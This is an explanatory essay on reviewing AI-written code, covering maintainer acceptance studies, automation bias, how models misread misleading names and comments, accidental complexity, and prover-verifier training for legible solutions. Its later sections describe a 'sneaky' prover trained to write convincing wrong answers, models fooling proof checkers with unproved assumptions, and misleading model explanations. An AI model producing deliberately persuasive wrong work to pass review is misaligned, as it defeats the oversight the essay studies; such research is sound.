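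METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged. For example, if they accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR would report an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%.

Some rejections were about code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. In others, the maintainers said that the patch broke other code or didn't solve the original problem. So these reviewers didn't approve every patch that passed the tests, and they reported functional problems that the tests had missed.

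We can't get a detection rate from this, because METR didn't independently establish which patches contained bugs. A maintainer who rejected a patch for its style may have missed a bug, and some accepted patches may have been wrong too. The conditions were also favourable, since the maintainers knew the projects well and could earn a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and the human versions of the patches changed only about 17 lines on average. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of acceptable patches may well be higher now.

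In a smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered none ready to merge. Four of the patches had passed all the human author's tests. One of those four still lacked its core functionality, all four included too few tests, and two had other code quality problems. Four patches are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a reviewer can find plenty to object to even when the logic is right. Those objections may take up attention that the reviewer needs for checking the logic.

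### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to check less when an automated system makes recommendations, could let one mistake cause several others. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example from its proposed review system, which uses several AI agents. An agent might link a change to the wrong bug report, and the change's author might approve the link without checking it. Other agents would then summarise the change in the wrong context and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise.

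To show automation bias, an experiment has to compare people who have an automated source to rely on with people who don't, because people also approve wrong code when no machine is involved. Lubo Argumedo's participants, for example, tended to assume that wrong methods were right. Kaufman and colleagues didn't test their participants on human-written assertions, so those participants may have been doing the same thing.

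Experiments that vary what reviewers are told about who wrote the code give little support to the idea that people relax as soon as they hear an AI wrote it. When told this, participants in Khojah and colleagues' study looked at the code longer, and those in Tang and colleagues' study fixed more bugs. Bertram and colleagues' students accepted machine-labelled patches slightly more often (60% compared with 52%), but a gap of that size could easily be chance in such a small study. All of these people knew that researchers were watching them, and most had only an hour or two of work to do, so a reviewer who has approved fifty good AI changes in a row may behave quite differently.

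By contrast, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) used eye tracking and found that programmers paid less visual attention to code from Copilot than to code from sessions with a human partner. This is worrying for programmers who accept suggestions while writing, but part of the difference may come from how the code appears. Copilot inserts several lines at once, while two people working together see the code as one of them types it. The programmers were also writing code, and they might look more carefully if their task were to review it.

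### When an AI reviews the code first

The clearest sign of automation bias comes from an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers who started from an AI's review mostly focused on the parts of the code it mentioned. The 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from ChatGPT's review, and a third from a review that the researchers had prepared to list every planted problem but presented as automated.

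| | From scratch | ChatGPT's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average, minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers reported half of the planted problems both with and without ChatGPT's reviews, even though those reviews already contained an average of 42% of the problems. If developers with the reviews had kept all of these and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%. That is probably too much to expect, because the problems that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. Still, the result suggests that developers did much less searching of their own when they had the reviews.

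This looks like the kind of automation bias in which people miss problems the tool doesn't flag. In one program, for example, ChatGPT didn't flag a line that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Developers did reject some of its findings, keeping an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 problems it raised. Most of the additional problems in their reviews were minor.

The result may not fully apply to missed bugs. Only 22% of the planted problems in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional defects. The others included duplicated code and misleading documentation. Tufano and colleagues also used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

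A better AI reviewer would presumably bring results closer to those of the complete review, where developers kept practically every comment and so reported nearly all the problems. But they succeeded almost entirely because of the automated review. All of its comments about the planted problems were right, so the experiment can't show how often developers would have caught a confidently worded but wrong comment.

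The automated reviews didn't save time either. Developers who had them took longer on average, although the difference wasn't statistically significant, and reading and checking the comments probably used up any time they saved on searching. Automated reviews may also slow developers down in practice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, which took longer on average to close with automated reviews. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones.

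Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has finished. The reviewer would then search the whole change before the tool's comments could narrow their attention, and the comments could still point out what they missed. Nobody in their experiment worked in that order, so the benefit is a guess, and reviewers who know an AI will check the code afterwards might search less from the start. Waiting also means reviewers search without comments that can direct them to bugs they would otherwise overlook. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which seeing existing review comments helped people find certain types of bug.

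## Do AI reviewers have the same trouble with confusing code?

The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment mostly looked at the code that the AI's review had flagged. If other reviewers do the same, they will tend to miss whatever the AI missed, so it matters whether the same code confuses both people and models. A model that handled tangled logic well and ignored reassuring comments would help most where people are weakest. So far, models seem to share some of people's weaknesses but not others.

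### Surprising code

A language model splits code into tokens and assigns each one a probability based on the tokens before it. A token's perplexity is one divided by that probability, so a token with a 1-in-500 chance has a perplexity of 500. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared perplexities from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for code, with programmers' brain responses to the same Java snippets.

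The brain recordings came from an earlier experiment by Bergum and colleagues, in which 24 people worked out the output of code snippets with and without atoms of confusion. Electrodes at the front of the scalp picked up a stronger signal about 0.6 seconds after a reader's eyes reached an atom than after they reached the clear equivalent. People reading ordinary prose show the same signal when a sentence ends with a plausible but unexpected word.

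Perplexity also rose at the atoms. In one snippet, subtracting 1 from a variable in the middle of a larger expression gave a peak score of 555, compared with 1 when the subtraction had its own line. Among the confusing snippets, atoms with higher perplexity tended to produce stronger brain responses (rank correlation 0.47), but the clear versions showed almost no such relationship (0.05).

So similar parts of the code were unexpected to this model and these programmers, but they may not have made the same mistakes. A model can give `013` a low probability and still convert it correctly, or give other code a high probability and misread it. Perplexity also isn't very selective in finding confusing code. Its peaks picked out 64% of the known atoms, but the method flagged almost as many regions in the clear snippets (112) as in the confusing ones (115).

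### Good explanations and worse predictions

*Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), a pilot study at the University of Twente, tested understanding more directly. Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor took C++ code from three widely used libraries and made versions with and without ten confusing patterns, most of them atoms from the original experiments. They asked ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot to explain the code and predict its output, and asked Gemini only to predict the output.

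The models' explanations were correct almost every time, with or without the confusing pattern. The one exception was numbers in base 8, where accuracy fell to 90% because the models read numbers like `013` as decimal, the same mistake students make.

Confusing code hurt predictions more, though only for a few patterns. With base-8 numbers, ChatGPT's score fell from five out of five to two, and Copilot's from five to four. Both lost one point when the code omitted braces. ChatGPT's score also fell from four to two on an old C++ idiom for restricting which types a function accepts. Five samples per pattern are far too few to measure these effects, and even the drop from five to two could easily be chance.

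Some patterns that confuse people, such as `V1 = V2++` and expressions that depend on the order of operations, made no difference to any of the models. A plausible reason is that reading such patterns correctly mostly requires knowing a rule of the language, and current models have learned these rules well.

Van de Wetering and colleagues suggest that models can write good explanations by recognising familiar patterns, without working out what the code does at each step. When reviewing the `should_lock_account` function from earlier, a model could say that it returns `True` when the last three login attempts all failed. That explanation is fluent and matches the function's name and comment, but it's wrong, and a model could write it without following the loop. A better test is to ask what the function returns after two failures, a success and another failure, because relying on the comment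 gives the wrong answer.

Complexity seems to widen the gap between explaining code and predicting its output. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) asked two older models to predict the output of 300 Python functions. For 60 of the functions, they also asked about the code's purpose, the role of a variable or an unusual case.

| Model and task | Correct on simple functions | Correct on complex functions |
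|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, predicting output | 94% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, answering questions | 100% | 75% |
| CodeLlama 7B, predicting output | 87% | 47% |
| CodeLlama 7B, answering questions | 90% | 60% |

The complex functions came mostly from harder problem sets, so complexity may not explain the whole drop. The prompt also required the models to give only the final value, without intermediate steps, so models that reason step by step before answering should do better.

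A correct prediction doesn't prove understanding either. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues cite a benchmark, CoRE, which showed that models can give the right output while getting the intermediate steps wrong. One of the professionals who thought aloud about C code did the same.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models rely on familiar meanings. The researchers gave 11 models the written rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. With the usual rules, the best accuracy was about 90%. When they swapped the meanings of common symbols, so that `+` subtracted, or made the programs more complex, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. Few models could write out each step of a long program run, and the best succeeded only 35% of the time.

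Reviewers rarely see a `+` that subtracts, but they do see functions with familiar names that behave unusually. A model that relies on the familiar meaning could misjudge these functions in the same way.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often, or justify a wrong decision with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached it. Asking an AI reviewer to explain its decisions therefore won't necessarily help a person spot its mistakes.

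### Misleading names

Models follow misleading names much as some people do. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same functions with their original names, with placeholders such as `var0`, and with names from an unrelated function. When the names came from an unrelated function, the models' answers often moved towards what that function did. Changing the prompt or training the models further didn't remove the effect. The effect was smaller when the models could find the answer in the nearby code without the name. The models were old, and the best known were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

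Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, provide a rare direct comparison. They gave small models 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had already tried, and asked for the output. This table shows the students and the two strongest models:

| | Original code | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Scrambled control flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40% | 39% | 38% | 34% |
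| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% | 57% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% | 38% |

Meaningless names barely lowered the models' scores, but misleading names lowered them by 11 or 12 points, compared with about two for the students. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the originals (56% compared with 40%). Le and colleagues think these students relied less on names and more on the code's structure. That may be right, but these students were a subgroup of only 50 undergraduates, so the improvement could be due to chance.

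The functions that people found hard were also hard for models trained to reason before answering. Models without that training showed almost no such pattern, but they got only about 10 to 25% of the answers right on any version, so any difference between easy and hard functions would be difficult to detect.

### Comments that vouch for the code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether superficial changes affect a model's judgment of whether code is correct. They collected correct and incorrect solutions to programming contest problems in five languages and removed all the comments. They then asked six models, which couldn't run the code, whether each solution was correct, both before and after changes that didn't affect what the code did.

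These are the results for GPT-4o on Python.

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 |
| A comment says the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 43.2 |
| A comment says an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% | 45.4 |
| A comment says a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 50.6 |
| Random strings replace the variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 42.7 |
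| Comments misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.0 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell most, by 26.7 points, on correct Java programs whose comments misdescribed the task, because it rejected more of them. The same comments made it better at rejecting wrong programs.

Claims of correctness were the bigger problem for catching bugs. They raised the false positive rate on Python by 12 points for GPT-4o and by 25 points for Llama 3.1 70B (from 16.5% to 41.9%). Describing a change as complete and fully tested is much the same claim, although Moon and colleagues tested only short comments in the code.

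The last column shows that GPT-4o remained about as good at telling correct programs from wrong ones. Most of the changes made it either more lenient or stricter with both. That's still a problem for a team that relies on its verdicts, since a more lenient reviewer lets more bugs through. But a stricter threshold might fix some of the problem, which it couldn't do if the model had become unable to follow the logic.

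Random variable names also made GPT-4o more lenient. This is odd, because there's no sign that people trust code more when they can't understand its names. Moon and colleagues suggest that models may treat long, strange names as a sign of sophistication.

Asking a model to write test cases before judging a program helped a little. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, this roughly halved the average effect of the changes on wrong programs, but the model also accepted fewer correct, unaltered programs (64%, down from 80%).

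None of these changes matches the most worrying case for AI-written code, where a comment states the right rule above code that doesn't follow it.

### Finding the same bug twice

A reviewer has to find bugs as well as give verdicts. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) put simple bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, into 1,307 Python and Java programs. They told ten models what each program should do and asked which line was wrong. When a model found the bug, they changed something irrelevant in the program and asked again. The models missed the same bug 78% of the time.

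Misleading variable names reduced accuracy the least, leaving the models with 29% accuracy on bugs they had already found. Accuracy was 26% with misleading comments and 20% with added code that never ran or had no effect. Such added code seems to affect models more than the experiments on people would suggest, but those experiments used programs of about four lines, while Haroon and colleagues used programs of at least 50 lines.

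The 78% figure probably overstates the effect. If a model's answers vary between attempts, some of its first successes were lucky, and it would fail to repeat them even if the programs had not changed. A model with a 40% chance of finding each bug on any attempt would, on average, miss 60% of its earlier finds on a second try. Running the model again on the unchanged programs would show how much of the loss comes from this variation.

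One of the paper's examples is also questionable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a bug in a chess puzzle program, then flagged a different line after the researchers changed some names and added a misleading comment. In the printed code, though, that line stores an empty list in place of each solution, which also looks like a bug.

The average includes several small open models, and the commercial ones were less affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the ten models, so the effect on those that review code in late 2026 could be much smaller. But successive versions of Claude and Gemini showed gains of only one or two points.

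### Position and formatting

Models and people both seem to do worse towards the end of what they read. In Haroon and colleagues' experiment, 56% of the bugs that models found were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last quarter. Fregnan and colleagues' participants likewise found the discount bug less often when its file came last. If this holds for current models, an AI review would be least useful towards the end of the code, where tired reviewers are also more likely to miss bugs.

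Formatting, however, seems to matter mainly to people. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all the spaces, line breaks and indentation that each language didn't require, then asked ten models to fill in missing code. On average, the models did about as well as they did with formatted code. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 80.0% of the problems without formatting and 79.1% with it. By contrast, people in Morzeck and colleagues' trial read code much more slowly without indentation.

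One exception was Gemini 1.5, which did noticeably worse when Pan and colleagues removed only one kind of formatting. They also tested code completion, not bug finding. Still, a model receives code as a sequence of tokens, so visual structure is less useful to it than to a person scanning a page.

### When the author and reviewer are similar models

If a model misreads a request, a second copy of the model may well misread it in the same way. Suppose the first copy takes "three failed attempts" to mean three in total and writes a clear function that counts them. A reviewer that shares this misunderstanding could follow every line and still approve the function, so making the code more readable wouldn't help.

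*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether two reviews find more errors when they come from different models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code and 20 tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. One review by a fresh session of Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, together found 56.7%.

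This only weakly supports Monperrus's advice to use several different models. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A weaker model from a different developer did no better than the author's own model, which had the highest score for a single review on the ten pieces of code.

The errors were also planted, so they weren't necessarily the kind that Claude makes by itself. A same-model reviewer should have the most trouble with the model's natural mistakes, which this experiment didn't test. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which, on one benchmark, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater for more accurate models. Using a reviewer from another company may therefore provide less independence as models improve.

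A model might also rate code too highly when a similar model wrote it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) lists this as a possible bias in models that judge code, since they might favour a familiar style. However, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found that models are very poor at recognising their own code. When five models had to judge whether they had written a program, their accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to pick their own program from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one.

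Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model with a clear preference for its own solutions when it judged quality. The preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and type annotations and replaced local names with neutral ones, even though the programs still passed as many tests. The preference therefore apparently depended on the code's style rather than on knowing who wrote it. Any author with the same style could benefit, including a model from another company.

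Removing names and comments before an AI review might therefore make the verdict fairer. But it would also remove accurate comments that help a reviewer notice a missing rule, so the reviewer should get the original request separately. Barkhordar and Thapa measured preferences and didn't test whether models find more bugs when names and comments are removed.

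## Can correct code from stronger models stay reviewable?

A correct program still causes trouble if its reviewers can't tell that it is correct. They can reject working code or approve it on trust, in which case they would have approved a wrong program just as readily.

Stronger models should make fewer mistakes, but Burns and colleagues expect them to write code that people can't judge. Whether this is avoidable depends partly on how much of the code's difficulty comes from the problem itself and how much a rewrite could remove.

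### Essential and accidental complexity

Fred Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulties of software into essence and accidents. The essence is the structure of concepts behind a program, including its data and algorithms. The accidents are difficulties that programmers face at a given time but that aren't inherent in software, such as having to think in terms of bits and registers. High-level languages removed most of that work, and Brooks reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He believed that most of the remaining effort went into the concepts, so better tools for expressing them couldn't bring another large gain.

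In *Out of the Tar Pit*, Moseley and Marks (2006) use a stricter test. They call complexity essential only if it belongs to the problem as the users see it. If a team could possibly satisfy the users without dealing with some piece of complexity, that piece is accidental. A loop counter is accidental, for example, because the users don't know what one is. They conclude that much of the complexity in existing software is accidental, and they mainly blame state, meaning stored values that change as the program runs.

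Brooks counts algorithms as part of the essence of software, but Moseley and Marks would usually count a clever one as accidental complexity, because their ideal world has no need for speed. They accept that real programs need speed and so can't avoid some accidental complexity.

### Real exceptions and needless flags

Suppose a library wants a function that gives the length of a loan in days:

```python
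def loan_days(item, borrower):
    if item == "reference book":
        return 0
    if item == "film":
        return 7
    if item == "new novel":
        return 14
    if item == "sheet music" and borrower == "choir":
        return 120
    if borrower == "teacher":
        return 60
    return 21
```

The function has a cyclomatic complexity of 7, and every decision in it comes from the library's rules. A model could move the rules into a table and write a short loop that returns the first matching row's number of days. Adding rules would then leave the complexity score unchanged. But a reviewer would still have to compare every row with the library's rules, and the order of the rows would still matter. For example, a teacher who borrows a film gets 7 days because the film rule comes first, and only the library can confirm whether that is right.

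Brooks describes much of this kind of complexity as arbitrary, since it comes from the institutions that software has to serve. He argues that redesigning the software alone cannot remove it. The library could drop its exception for choirs, but that would change the problem the software has to solve.

The next example has a much simpler rule. Delivery costs £4, or nothing if the basket comes to £50 or more. (All prices are positive whole pounds.)

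```python
class Basket:
    def __init__(self):
        self.prices = []
        self.total = 0
        self.free_delivery = False

    def add(self, price):
        self.prices.append(price)
        self.total += price
        if self.total >= 50:
            self.free_delivery = True

    def remove(self, price):
        self.prices.remove(price)
        self.total -= price
        if self.total < 50:
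            self.free_delivery = False

    def delivery_charge(self):
        if self.free_delivery:
            return 0
        return 4
```

This code is correct, but a reviewer can't confirm that by reading `delivery_charge` alone. They also have to check that every method that changes the prices keeps the total and the flag up to date. If someone later adds a method that empties the basket but doesn't update the flag, the customer's next small order could get free delivery.

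A rewrite can get rid of both stored values:

```python
    def delivery_charge(self):
        if sum(self.prices) >= 50:
            return 0
        return 4
```

Now `add` and `remove` need only one line each, and the reviewer has one comparison to check against the rule. Moseley and Marks call values like the total and the flag accidental state, because a program can recompute them when needed. They point out that every extra yes-or-no value doubles the number of possible program states. A shop with very large baskets might still keep a running total for speed.

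### Simple code that depends on a theorem

Rewriting helps less with this function, the Boyer–Moore majority vote algorithm. It takes a list of votes in which one candidate has more than half and returns that candidate.

```python
def majority_winner(votes):
    count = 0
    for vote in votes:
        if count == 0:
            leader = vote
        if vote == leader:
            count += 1
        else:
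            count -= 1
    return leader
```

The text is simple, with one loop and two `if` statements, but it isn't obvious why the function works. Tracing it can even make a reviewer more doubtful. Here is what happens when A wins with four votes out of seven:

| Vote | `leader` afterwards | `count` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | A | 2 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | A | 0 |
| C | C | 1 |
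| A | C | 0 |
| A | A | 1 |

After the fifth vote, `leader` is C, which has one vote while A and B have two each. A reviewer who trusts the name could easily reject the function. A better name, such as `candidate`, would prevent that mistake but wouldn't show that the final answer is always right.

A short argument does show that `leader` ends up as the winner. Whenever `count` goes down, we can pair the new vote with an earlier unpaired vote for the current `leader`. The two votes in a pair are for different candidates, so the winner has at most half of the paired votes. The winner has more than half of all the votes, so at least one of the winner's votes is unpaired at the end. Every unpaired vote at the end is for `leader`, so `leader` is the winner.

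Someone who could never have invented this argument can still check it in a few minutes, and a model that can write the function can presumably explain the argument in a comment. The reviewer could also ask for a simpler program that counts every candidate's votes and picks the candidate with the most, which needs no such argument but has to store a vote count for every candidate.

The prime test mentioned earlier is harder to justify. One version, the Miller–Rabin test with the constants 2, 3, 5 and 7, is right for every number below 3,215,031,751 but wrongly calls that number prime. Mathematicians found this limit with a computer search, and no short argument leads to it. A comment can cite the search, but the reviewer then has to trust it or repeat it. Trying every possible factor is easier to review and often fast enough for numbers of this size, but far too slow for the huge primes used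 in cryptography.

| Program | What a rewrite can remove | What an explanation can add | What the reviewer must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library loans | Any clutter around the rules | Where each rule comes from | Whether the rules and their order are what the library wants |
| Delivery charge | The stored total and flag | Very little | Whether a basket of exactly £50 qualifies |
| Majority vote | The need for an argument, if memory is plentiful | The pairing argument | Whether one candidate always has more than half |
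| Prime test | The need for the search, if speed doesn't matter | The source of the limit | Whether to trust the search, and whether every input is below the limit |

Reviewers may be able to check a strong model's code even if they couldn't have written it. But some programs may depend on arguments that are too long or specialised for any available reviewer to check. The team would then have to trust the argument or accept a slower program. An explanation is also useful only if the reviewer checks it. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, comments made people more confident even when the comments were inaccurate or incomplete.

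The volume of code also limits review. Reviewers in Baum and colleagues' experiment spent between 3 and 16 seconds per line on average, depending on the change, and missed many of the bugs. At that pace, one person working full time would need between five months and two years to read a million lines. Brooks would expect a program of that size to be even harder to review, because its parts interact and complexity grows faster than length. Moseley and Marks agree that complexity grows this way in most current systems, but they doubt that it would if programmers managed state and the order of execution better.

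### How much of the difficulty is accidental?

Brooks, like Moseley and Marks, argues mostly from experience, and according to ACCU's *Reasoning about Complexity*, nobody has a good measure of accidental complexity yet. It can be studied indirectly by writing the same program in several ways and seeing whether some versions are easier to check. If they are, at least part of the difficulty of checking the others was accidental.

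In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) did this with an automatic checker instead of a human reader. They had an AI agent write four versions of a solution to each of 73 programming exercises. The versions used either loops or recursion (functions that call themselves) and stored their data in either arrays or lists. For each kind of data, the agent first wrote a contract stating exactly what the result had to be. It then added hints for a proof, and the tool Why3 tried to prove that each version met its contract for every permitted input. When a proof failed, the agent had two chances to repair it.

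| | Loops | Recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays | 35 of 73 proved | 44 of 73 proved |
| Lists | 35 of 73 proved | 40 of 73 proved |

The tool proved all four versions correct for 24 exercises and none for another 24. For the other 25, it proved some versions but not others, which suggests that the way the agent wrote the program affected whether the tool could prove it correct.

Yu and Martins think recursion did better because many of the contracts also used recursive definitions, so the proof could follow the structure of the code. Proving a loop correct requires an invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass and is strong enough to imply the final result. Invariants can be hard to find even for simple code. In one exercise, a short loop moves through two arrays of numbers and skips positions it no longer needs. For the proof, the agent had to state why a skipped position could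 never lead to a better answer later, and a human reviewer would need the same reason.

Many of the failures seem to have come from missing arguments of this kind. All 138 unproved programs had passed their tests, and 62 had only one unproved goal. In one case, Yu and Martins added the missing facts by hand, and the proof then succeeded without any change to the program's behaviour.

These results don't measure what share of the difficulty is accidental in ordinary software. Yu and Martins started with about 2,900 exercises and kept only those that suited the tool. The agent also wrote each version only once, so some of the mixed results may be luck. The overall gap between recursion and loops (84 proofs compared with 70, out of 146 each) could also be chance, since a simple test that ignores how versions are paired by exercise gives *p* ≈ 0.1. The 24 exercises with no proofs aren't necessarily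 hard in essence, because a better tool might prove them.

Many programmers are more used to loops than to recursion, so the version that is easiest to prove could be harder for them to read. Still, generating four versions takes little compute, and a team could review whichever one its reviewers find easiest to check.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers could also train a model to write clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with worked solutions to school maths problems. They wanted people to accept correct solutions without becoming easier to fool with wrong ones.

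In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained models, although nobody had rewarded the model for confusing people. If the same happens with code, rewarding a model for passing even perfect tests could make its programs harder to review.

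Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The team trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The team trained the prover on a separate set of problems, telling it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover had to write wrong ones that did.

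The next round started with fresh copies of both models, but the verifier's examples now included the latest tricks, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

For each problem and role, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. The reward depended on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch. If *V*′ was above zero, the prover received *V*′ for a solution that fitted its role and −*V*′ for one that didn't. If *V*′ was zero or below, it received −1. So the helpful prover was penalized for a correct solution if the verifier scored it below the batch average.

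A different reward, which prioritised fitting the prover's role over convincing the verifier, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could identify which one had written a solution without finding the mistake. A reviewer who has learned that bad code usually looks messy could fail in much the same way.

The verifier's size also mattered. The main verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of such a similar model.

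### What people could judge, and what it cost

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They dropped four people who did no better than guessing, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

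Solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, which surprised the team because nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. When the team instead rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, human accuracy didn't improve significantly, but that comparison comes from a flawed pilot study with ten people.

A more worrying result from the same pilot is that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could explain some of the decline, but the sneaky prover's mistakes did become subtler. A developer who used this method would have to keep that version of the model from being used for real work.

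The clearer solutions were also less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained just to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. For code, a loss like that could cancel out the benefit, because reviewers might catch a larger share of the wrong programs but have many more of them to catch.

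### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell partly because the model had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to convince a reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to turn the result into a clear justification.

Kim and Lee first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer. A "sneaky" translator, which had access to the right answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers.

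| Model | Correct answers on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the single model is less convincing. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model could not reason privately before writing its solution, which may explain much of its low score. The models were also small and old.

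More importantly, Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translations. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but wrong solutions can be short and well structured too. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and in those cases a translator that keeps the solver's answer has to write a clear argument for a wrong answer.

Kim and Lee's reward does little to prevent this, because it gives the translator little incentive to make a wrong answer look doubtful. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses points for a translation that the verifier rates as more convincing than average, but it loses even more for a less convincing one.

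### What transfer to code would need

Both experiments used problems with a single known answer, so the training software could check every solution automatically. Checking programs would require thorough tests, because with weak tests the verifier would learn to accept some wrong programs. Kirchner and colleagues left code for future work.

A translator for code would also need a stricter standard of faithfulness than the one in Kim and Lee's experiment, where a translation was faithful if it ended with the same number. A rewritten program should behave like the original on every input, including rare ones. The team then has to decide which version to run. If it runs the clear version, reviewers have read the code in use, but the translation, like any rewrite, might have introduced bugs. If it runs the original for speed, reviewers have read a different program, and someone has to show that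 the two always behave the same way.

For the majority-vote function, the translator might do better to leave the code alone and add the pairing argument. The verifier would then have to check both the argument and whether the code follows it. A machine-checked proof could handle some of this checking, but a model can fool a proof checker too, much as the sneaky prover fools the verifier. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which trains models to write programs together with proofs, warns that a proof checker can certify programs that no engineer would accept, for example when the model adds assumptions that the checker accepts without proof. The training therefore includes a separate audit that can overrule the checker.

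Catching one set of tricks doesn't guarantee catching others. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a low average error on some set of tasks from a limit on false acceptance that holds whatever the prover does. Kirchner and colleagues tested several kinds of sneaky prover but had no simple way to test them all, so their results concern average error and don't establish such a limit. That may be enough for a model that merely makes mistakes, but it is less reassuring for one that has learned to get bad code approved.

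Researchers should first test whether rewriting a strong model's code helps people review it at all. An experiment could give reviewers the model's programs in three forms: as written, rewritten more simply, and rewritten with an explanation. Half the programs should contain bugs that the rewriting preserves, and reviewers should have minutes or hours for each one instead of 45 seconds. If the clearer forms led reviewers to accept more correct programs but raised the false positive rate by as much, the rewriting would have made the code more persuasive without making it easier to check.

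## Can tests and proofs replace reading the code?

If people could establish that a program is correct without reading it, it might not matter how hard the program is to read. Jain would rely on tests to do this, and Kleppmann on proofs. Either way, somebody still has to describe what the program should do in a form a machine can check, and that description can be wrong too.

### What a few simple tests miss

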